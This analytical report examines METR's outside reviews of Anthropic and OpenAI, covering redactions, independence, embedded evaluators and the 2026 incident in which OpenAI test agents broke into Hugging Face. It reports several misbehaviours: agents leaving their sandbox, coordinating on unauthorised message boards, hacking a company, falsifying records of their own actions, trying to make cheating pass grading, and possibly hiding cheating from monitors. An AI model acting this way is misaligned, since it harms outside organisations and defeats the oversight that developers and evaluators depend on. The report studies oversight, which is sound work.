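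METR also found a factual error. Anthropic had written that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and published reviews of both the original and the anticipated version.

A larger objection was that Anthropic had set itself the wrong target. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research, AI research would not be fully automated. Progress could still speed up enormously, with much the same dangers as full automation.

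METR (2026) judged the evidence in the report inadequate and, on that evidence alone, would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports that the public model had automated any dangerous field of research.

| | October 2025 review | May 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Time from official start to publication | About ten weeks | About nine weeks |
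| Nonpublic evidence | Unredacted report, internal review, test samples, answers to a checklist | Internal review, survey questions, some monitoring results, summaries of follow-ups with staff |
| Interviews to check the company's answers | One | None described |
| Issues METR listed | 3 significant, 9 minor | 5 significant, 4 minor; one fewer of each after the expected corrections |
| Did Anthropic's evidence support its conclusion? | Yes | No |
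| Did METR agree with the conclusion? | Yes | Yes, because of outside evidence |
| Anthropic's power over METR's text | Review before publication | Redactions and a general veto |

The two reports dealt with different risks, so the comparison is rough, but METR was clearly more candid in the May review. It told readers that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, and that METR wanted to limit such powers to redaction in future. The May investigation was not obviously deeper than the March one. METR had more practice by then and could draw on answers to more than two dozen questions from the March review, but it did less to check Anthropic's account against what individual employees knew.

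### Reviews that come after the release

In its March and May reviews, METR relied partly on people having used Opus 4.6 for weeks or months without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but a reviewer who has to give an opinion before a model is released doesn't have it. In May METR wrote that without outside evidence it would probably have demanded much more information from Anthropic.

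The value of a clean record also depends on how well people notice incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth only in August, when it was gathering transcripts to share with METR and came across a set that the scan had missed.

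That fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. When METR cited the model's clean public record in March, Anthropic did not yet know about the incident. It happened in testing, not in public use, and METR's conclusion may well have been right anyway. But it is a good reason to give less weight to the absence of known incidents, especially for a risk such as sabotage, where a capable model would try to avoid detection. This was also the second time that preparing evidence for METR led Anthropic to correct its own account.

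### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published a broader assessment of its own, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

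All four companies let METR test their most capable internal models, read their chain of thought and see some nonpublic information, including how the companies used the models. Anthropic also let a METR researcher work inside the company for three weeks. METR combined what it learned with its own benchmarks, open-ended challenges for the agents and reports of past misbehaviour. It organised the evidence around whether the agents had the means to cause harm, whether they had a motive, and whether safeguards left them an opportunity.

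According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish, or to look as if they had finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. It found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and had weaknesses.

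METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment and might have had a motive to do so. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Several parts of this argument depended on what the companies told METR. METR thought that monitoring the chain of thought was likely to work because the most capable models could not do long sequences of reasoning without writing them out. It based this on its own tests, information about the models' architecture, and the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. It also relied on companies' private reports of incidents, which could not include any that the companies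 had missed, as Anthropic had missed one in January.

The companies also had some control over publication. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies could then approve which nonpublic evidence METR released, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement. METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

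The project's design improved on reviewing a single model at launch, because a periodic assessment can cover internal models without waiting for a product release. Such models can do damage before anyone outside the developer has heard of them. METR also chose the question itself, unlike in its reviews of Anthropic's documents.

### More access, less public evidence

In August 2026 Anthropic published another *Risk Report* (2026), which METR reviewed in two parts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company kept its rating for automated R&D at "low", but with less confidence than before.

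METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was fairly light and drew only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could again veto the review or redact any part of it, five months after METR had said it hoped to end vetoes. Anthropic redacted nothing. After feedback, METR changed some wording and improved a method but kept its conclusions. METR's access had therefore not grown steadily since the first review, though the reviewers expected different terms in future.

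The November review of the R&D section was part of a much deeper investigation, for which METR staff worked at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR could reach this judgement partly because it had read the private report. In the public version, Anthropic had said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of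 the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement may have been literally accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. Only someone with access to both versions could have pointed this out. To its credit, Anthropic let METR do so.

Alongside the review, METR published its own estimate, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent.

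Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

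Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a company trains its models would help competitors, and faster competitors could make the risk worse. But this meant METR learned far more than in October 2025 while the public could follow much less of the argument. Readers of the first review could examine largely the same evidence as METR and disagree, whereas in November they mostly had to decide whether to trust METR.

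Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was worthwhile despite them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) also suggested that Congress should ask to see the full version and subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would not require the company's consent, but Congress would need people who could interpret what it received.

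A more basic problem with relying on expert judgement here is that, according to Ajeya Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal opinion. She thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not yet make structured claims that someone could cleanly confirm or refute. A financial auditor can keep a client's papers secret because other accountants broadly know what the auditor did with them, but there is no such shared understanding yet of how to assess whether a company might lose control of its models.

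### What money does not solve

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, calls METR "an independent monitoring group". That description is mostly fair with respect to funding. METR's money comes from foundations and individual donors, with some support from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction. It also has a conflict-of-interest policy and commits to disclosing any conflict it cannot remove.

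In August 2026 METR, which had roughly 35 employees, announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is about seven times the annual budget of the US government's AI centre. With that much funding, METR should be able to displease or lose a donor without dismissing researchers.

The exception is free model use, which AI companies give METR in large amounts and which it needs for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this is payment in another form, because model use is the main thing these companies sell and METR's share could be worth many millions of dollars. Free model use is less compromising than cash because METR cannot spend it on salaries. METR could presumably also use some of the $71 million to pay the normal price for public models, which would remove the objection at least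 for those models. Like the government institutes, it cannot buy access to unreleased models.

Gyges also points to indirect financial ties. The charitable funder Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, once supported the Alignment Research Center, METR's former parent. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits to having no proof. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and was an author of the pilot report that METR reviewed in October 2025. None of this shows that anyone influenced a review, but an accounting firm with similar ties to a client would have to explain them.

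The criticism of social ties seems more serious, because a larger budget would not remove them. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those companies' staff. Gyges notes that rules for accountants would generally treat an auditor as having a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. The field is small, and people who understand frontier models have often worked or studied together, so a strict version of that rule might exclude many of the best reviewers. METR could still keep people with close ties to Anthropic off reviews of Anthropic, and say publicly that it had done so.

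METR's record does not settle these doubts. METR was willing to criticise Anthropic in its May review, but it agreed with Anthropic's overall rating of the risk in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026. It could have agreed each time because the risk really was low, or because it felt free to criticise the methods but not to reject the conclusion.

METR would depend on Anthropic for evidence even if it had no financial ties or friendships there. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement for evaluators, who should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on equity and financial independence. But it can't review an unpublished risk report unless Anthropic provides it, which is a clear operational dependence. Losing access could eventually affect METR's income too, since its report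 to supporters presents its "unprecedented access" as one of the main achievements they funded.

### When the risk is not low

In its October 2025 review, METR thought Opus 4 might be able to hide bad intentions, but this hardly affected its conclusion because the model was not capable enough to do much harm. The same disagreement about a more capable model could decide the outcome of a review. METR labels an issue "critical" if it would make METR reject a report's main conclusion, and it did not use that label in the October 2025 review or the updated May review. Nobody therefore knows how Anthropic would respond to a critical issue, or whether METR would hold its position if a delay could cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

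One researcher who praised the October 2025 process thought such reviews could give a reasonably accurate picture of the risk as long as companies did not brazenly lie. But the researcher doubted how well they would work once the risk was large and the pressure greater, and saw the choice of a bad or biased reviewer as a particular danger. A company that expects an unfavourable opinion from METR may be able to hire a different reviewer instead of censoring METR.

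Anthropic chose METR and decided which parts of its risk reports METR would examine. A good review of one section can easily make a whole report look better checked than it is. METR did not review two sections of the February 2026 report, on chemical and biological weapons, and said it lacked the expertise to judge them. In August, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers for such weapons had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it raised its rating of part of that risk.

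Someone other than Anthropic's managers could choose the reviewer and the sections to be reviewed. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, can request an outside review of a risk report but had not done so for the August one (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). If the trust made these choices, managers would find it harder to avoid a critic, though the trust is still part of the company's own governance. Anthropic has also begun working with other evaluators, including SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consultancy Accenture. More reviewers would help if several assessed the same claim, but much less if each reviewed a separate section.

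### The four tests

METR provides the clearest evidence so far that outsiders can become skilled at judging a whole safety argument. It found a survey answer that Anthropic had miscounted, a question that could not support the conclusion drawn from it, and a description of training that did not hold up. Its staff probably learned some of this skill from repeated access to companies. But their criticism of the survey also drew on a trial with open-source developers, which METR could run without any company's confidential documents, so structured access was only part of how they learned.

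METR's access has at times gone well beyond testing a model, to include Anthropic's internal reports, staff and training data on the company's progress. The amount of access Anthropic agreed to varied between reviews, and METR could not verify some of the most important figures.

METR chooses its own conclusions and has published several that were unfavorable to Anthropic, but it has less freedom to show the evidence for them. Anthropic had broad powers over the text of the reviews of October 2025, May 2026 and October 2026 but redacted nothing. It redacted heavily in November, when METR had seen much more information that Anthropic had reason to withhold.

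If Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR would keep its staff, funding and work with other developers, and it could still test public models, but it could not continue the reviews. METR would also have to consider how OpenAI, Google and Meta, which would have watched the dispute, would respond to its next request for access.

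## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: an outside investigation and the dismissals after it

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports dealt mostly with possible harms, but an actual one occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

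OpenAI invited METR to investigate the incident, and METR published its findings in August. By 1 October, OpenAI had dismissed METR's technical contact at the company and two of his colleagues.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August, for six days in all.

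OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly everything METR read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the hacking test contributed to their behaviour.

OpenAI asked for the last question. The question was reasonable, because the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken into in the intended way, and METR found that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. But the answer was also likely to shift some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the test.

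METR had just published its own proposal for such investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth, including the agents' "motives". Six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones in the proposal. The agreement left out three other topics: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. These topics matter most for judging whether OpenAI's next model will be safe.

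METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates it used about $400,000 in credits. That is 400 times what OpenAI offers an academic through its credit programme. METR also needed permissions that researchers can't buy. OpenAI's filters against hacking at first obstructed the analysis, and METR describes OpenAI's decision to lift them as crucial. OpenAI also let METR process ten times as much text per minute as its original limit allowed.

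### How METR found the gaps in its evidence

METR's main evidence was the message board and the agents' transcripts, which record each agent's reasoning and actions. METR began with part of the message board and about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. It asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts, as well as 1.2 million entries from the board, which arrived late on the last day of the first visit. In its first draft, METR wrote that it could not draw confident conclusions.

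On 3 August METR sent OpenAI a proposal for a much broader set of data. It also offered to continue without the data if its report could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose the second option, saying the full set would take substantial extra time to assemble.

During the second visit, METR measured how much was missing by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and trying to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those. OpenAI later traced six through a more detailed search. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with roughly 300 messages about the attack and concluded that METR's transcripts covered about 30 per cent of the activity.

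For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search that METR could understand. Some overlapped with the earlier ones, and the total came to about 1,300. METR drew another 100 messages and found a likely author for all but one.

The larger set changed the findings and made them more secure. METR learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified records of their own actions. It found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. The cases it noticed were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. If OpenAI had ended the investigation after the planned two days, METR would probably have missed the tampering.

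### A model that METR could not question

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model. METR could not query the model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

This was a sensible precaution, but it meant METR had to infer the causes of the behaviour from the record of a single chaotic episode. With access to the model, METR could have rerun the test using only solvable tasks, or told the agents that a person would read their transcripts, to see whether they still cheated. METR also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems and had to ask staff for each set it wanted.

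### Unreliable readers

Most of the transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens each, so three people could not read them in six days. METR gave much of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which METR could only partly check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

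GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident, so METR relied partly on a model involved in the attack to interpret the evidence about it. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent submitted harmful code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR found no specific case of its analysis agents lying, but was not confident that it would have caught one.

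Running another developer's open-weight model on OpenAI's machines might have avoided this conflict without sending confidential transcripts elsewhere, though the model might have analyzed them less well. METR could at least have used such a model to recheck a sample of the most important findings.

### Redactions and goodwill

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could give a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. OpenAI could remove any other nonpublic information from the report. METR states at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

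Readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important, but they can see in general terms what many of the redactions removed. For example, OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR had to paraphrase others. Readers can't check METR's interpretation of the paraphrased passages against the original wording.

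OpenAI also gave feedback on matters other than confidentiality, and METR made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. METR acknowledges that its work depends on strong relationships with companies. It also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. Both considerations affected how it drafted, edited and redacted the report, though it stands by its substantive conclusions.

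METR's own account is much better evidence of the pressure on evaluators than a critic's suspicion. METR's concern was partly for the public, which would learn less if companies stopped inviting investigators. Readers know that concern for OpenAI's goodwill influenced the report, but they can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

A LessWrong commenter on the report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* praised its authors but criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted neutral investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates transport accidents, by law if necessary. The criticism seems fair about editorial control, but it is too harsh about the evidence, because OpenAI eventually supplied more than a thousand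 unredacted transcripts and much of what METR had asked for.

### Checking OpenAI's account

OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, the same day as METR. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and the agreed scope did not include confirming its claims. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that METR and Redwood's assessment "informed its own analysis". Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it appears, because OpenAI had read METR's drafts and both reports relied on OpenAI's data.

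METR could still check some of what OpenAI had said publicly or told the investigators.

| OpenAI's account | What METR could establish |
|---|---|
| The last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July | Supported: the transcripts indicate that the agents lost access then, and Hugging Face gives the same date |
| A research model not intended for release was mainly responsible | Partly supported: the model ran about 95 per cent of the agents, but METR relied on OpenAI for its intended use |
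| The transcripts were unredacted | No sign of redaction, but METR relied on OpenAI's word |
| The agents broke in to steal solutions to the hacking test | Corrected: they seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the test was scored |
| A model first gained administrator access to an internal system on 26 June | Outside the scope |
| Agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, and compromised OpenAI's own systems after 13 July | Outside the scope |
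| OpenAI's explanation of why its safeguards failed, and its plans to fix them | Outside the scope |

The correction about motive matters most for safety. METR found that many agents were already confident their tasks had no legitimate solution and were looking for a way to make cheating pass as success. The Decoder had summarised OpenAI's July account as a theft of solutions. A developer worried about theft might hide the answers better, but that would do little about agents that try to deceive the grading system.

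News coverage emphasised a different correction. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that METR had found about 700 attackers "instead of one or two". METR was probably not correcting OpenAI on this point, because the company had already said in a conference talk that agents used shared message boards.

The largest omission from METR's report was OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI says it brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and help prevent future incidents. These advisers may have covered much of what METR could not, but METR's report gives readers no independent basis for judging whether OpenAI's fixes will work.

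### The dismissals

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal broke the news that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 1 October 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Journal reported that the dismissals concerned alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

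The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Two had previously worked for outside evaluators, Wang at the UK's AI Security Institute and Balesni as a founding member of Apollo Research.

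On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied engaging with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also denied leaking information to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They gave a separate account of each person's conduct:

- Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies for working with METR while the company was still developing them. The investigation had no precedent, and close communication was essential to building trust.
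- Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He had removed sensitive details before sharing documents, kept his managers informed and believed that senior staff supported the work.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes.

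*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a post in which Korbak said OpenAI had told him, in person but not in writing, that the reason for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was her access to the executive's email. Balesni thought all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

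OpenAI responded with a fuller statement on 9 October. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the company named the three researchers and said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its denial that the firings were "about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

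Korbak could be right that OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, and OpenAI could also be right that it was enforcing a rule about confidential information. But they disagree about whether there was a settled rule and whether he broke it. To judge this, outsiders would need to see the rule in force in August and what Korbak sent to METR, and neither side has published these. OpenAI may have good reasons not to discuss former employees in detail. The charge against Wang, as she describes it, does not involve outside evaluators, so the three cases may not share a cause.

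### Why outside reviewers need insiders

METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They explained how the company had selected the transcripts, and one helped METR examine nearly 19 million other entries in the system that held the message board. Some also told METR things it could hardly have learned from the files. Several said the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. Another said OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain why the agents accepted requests from one another.

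Both remarks were about topics outside the agreed scope, and METR could report them only as things staff had said. Neither side has connected them with the dismissals. But remarks like these can lead a reviewer to the right question, and a cautious employee could easily have kept quiet.

Suppose an evaluator asks an engineer whether a set of logs is complete. The engineer knows that the set includes everything the evaluator requested, but that a second system holds other relevant records. If she mentions the second system, her employer may decide that she has disclosed confidential information. If she says only that the set includes everything requested, her answer is true and nobody will blame her. She is more likely to give the second answer after seeing colleagues lose their jobs over unexplained rules. The evaluator would then report that the company had answered every question, without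 knowing about the second system.

Even a justified dismissal could have this effect if the remaining staff do not know which conduct broke the rules. So far, the main evidence that it has happened comes from the three former employees, who say their colleagues are now afraid to speak. The three know these colleagues, but they also have a stake in the dispute. The dismissals cannot have affected what staff told METR in August, because METR had already published its report when they happened.

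Enforcing clear rules strictly could also make a company more willing to host evaluators, since a company that can't trust its staff to protect secrets has good reason to keep outsiders away. But the rules need to be clear before the evaluators arrive, and METR started work the same day it reached its agreement with OpenAI. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend settling access rights, information handling and legal protections in advance, and suggest companies appoint staff to coordinate each review. Written permission for those staff to answer any question within the agreed scope would protect both them and the company. The dismissed researchers similarly asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

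### METR's terms at Anthropic

METR also looked into the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic, too, searched its own records first, and its initial scan missed one of the four.

At OpenAI, METR could check the company's selection of transcripts against the message board, which contained traces of agents whose transcripts were missing. Incidents in unrelated tests may leave no such shared record. An evaluator who receives the transcripts of four known cases cannot tell from them whether there was a fifth. To find out, the evaluator would need to search the developer's full logs or at least a random sample of them.

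METR's publishing terms with OpenAI differed from those for its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In May and October, Anthropic could veto a whole review. OpenAI could remove only nonpublic information, and it could not remove METR's general description of the scope and terms. Most of what METR learned at OpenAI was nonpublic, so OpenAI could in principle have removed most of the findings. But METR could still have told the public that it had investigated and which questions it had not been allowed to pursue. Neither company used its powers fully.

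### The four tests

The investigation is strong evidence of METR's skill. METR traced random messages and found a serious gap in the evidence that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI confirmed the result and supplied better data. METR acknowledges in its report that some of its detailed findings are less certain because it relied on AI agents.

METR had unusually good access to the raw evidence of the agents' actions and reasoning, and could question the staff who knew the systems. It could not query the main model or examine OpenAI's safeguards. A claim that such an incident will not happen again would depend heavily on those safeguards.

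METR had less freedom than in its Frontier Risk Report, for which it chose the question. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions with METR and could remove nonpublic findings. METR still published a detailed and unflattering account of the incident, but concern for its future relations with developers influenced some of the editing.

The weakest point of METR's access was its continuity, because OpenAI could have ended the work after any of the three visits and METR would have had no right to return. The former employees feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting evaluators' access. They urged OpenAI to keep the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Even if OpenAI keeps that promise, METR has lost the contact who knew its investigation best,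 and his successor will know that he was dismissed.

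## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, weeks after METR spent six days at OpenAI, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already made a similar promise that month. By late November, six METR employees had access to Anthropic's internal systems, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four evaluation groups. Under these arrangements, outsiders work inside a developer for weeks or months, and some can examine how it trains and monitors its models.

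### Why tests of a finished model are not enough

Outside evaluators have usually received a model only shortly before its launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late for some of the most serious risks, which can arise when a company uses a model internally before releasing it. For example, a misaligned model might try to sabotage its successor's training. OpenAI said it had never meant to release the main model in the attack on Hugging Face, so a test before launch would not have covered that model.

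Other risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and tests through an API can't reveal those procedures. Evaluation awareness is also a problem, because a finished model may behave well only when it detects a test.

If a model cheated often early in training but never does so in its final tests, training may have made it honest, or may have taught it to cheat only where nobody will notice. Someone testing the finished model would see the same good behaviour either way. An evaluator with the training records and earlier checkpoints could look for when the cheating stopped. If it stopped just after engineers began penalising the cheating that a monitor caught, the evaluator would have good reason to suspect that the model had learned to hide it.

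METR reports that in two three-week pilots in 2026, evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI tested how each company monitored its own AI agents and found previously unknown weaknesses at both companies.

### The pledges of September 2026

Amodei made his pledge in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. In the passage that Gyges quotes, Amodei says these evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. He called this arrangement the key step for verifying any agreement to slow AI development, and compared the evaluators to government supervisors who work inside banks.

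Altman promised employee-like access on 12 September. Charnock and colleagues note that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed general support for the approach.

Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's summary, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is a much weaker promise than Amodei's or Altman's, because a company could keep it, as summarised, by hiring a firm to test finished models through an API.

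### What the companies arranged

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consultancy Accenture, on 18 September (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, has the lead role. Anthropic also admitted that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and had begun talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

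OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its partners are METR, Apollo Research, the research lab Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. OpenAI says the access covers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

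| Arrangement | People and time | What the evaluators examine | Questions, money and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; Amodei promised ongoing access | Risks from Anthropic's models, using its internal tools and systems | METR publishes its assessments; Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Details still open in September; each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Anthropic pays |
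| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Four claims about whether models work against OpenAI's control | Two public reports, with redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site | OpenAI's internal tests of alignment | Findings for both OpenAI and the public |
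| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish what it learns |

Transluce's assignment is close to auditing. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended). If the tests miss these behaviours, every safety claim that cites a good result on those tests becomes weaker.

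Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve models. This safety work is valuable, but closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation than to assurance. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is some evidence of its independence.

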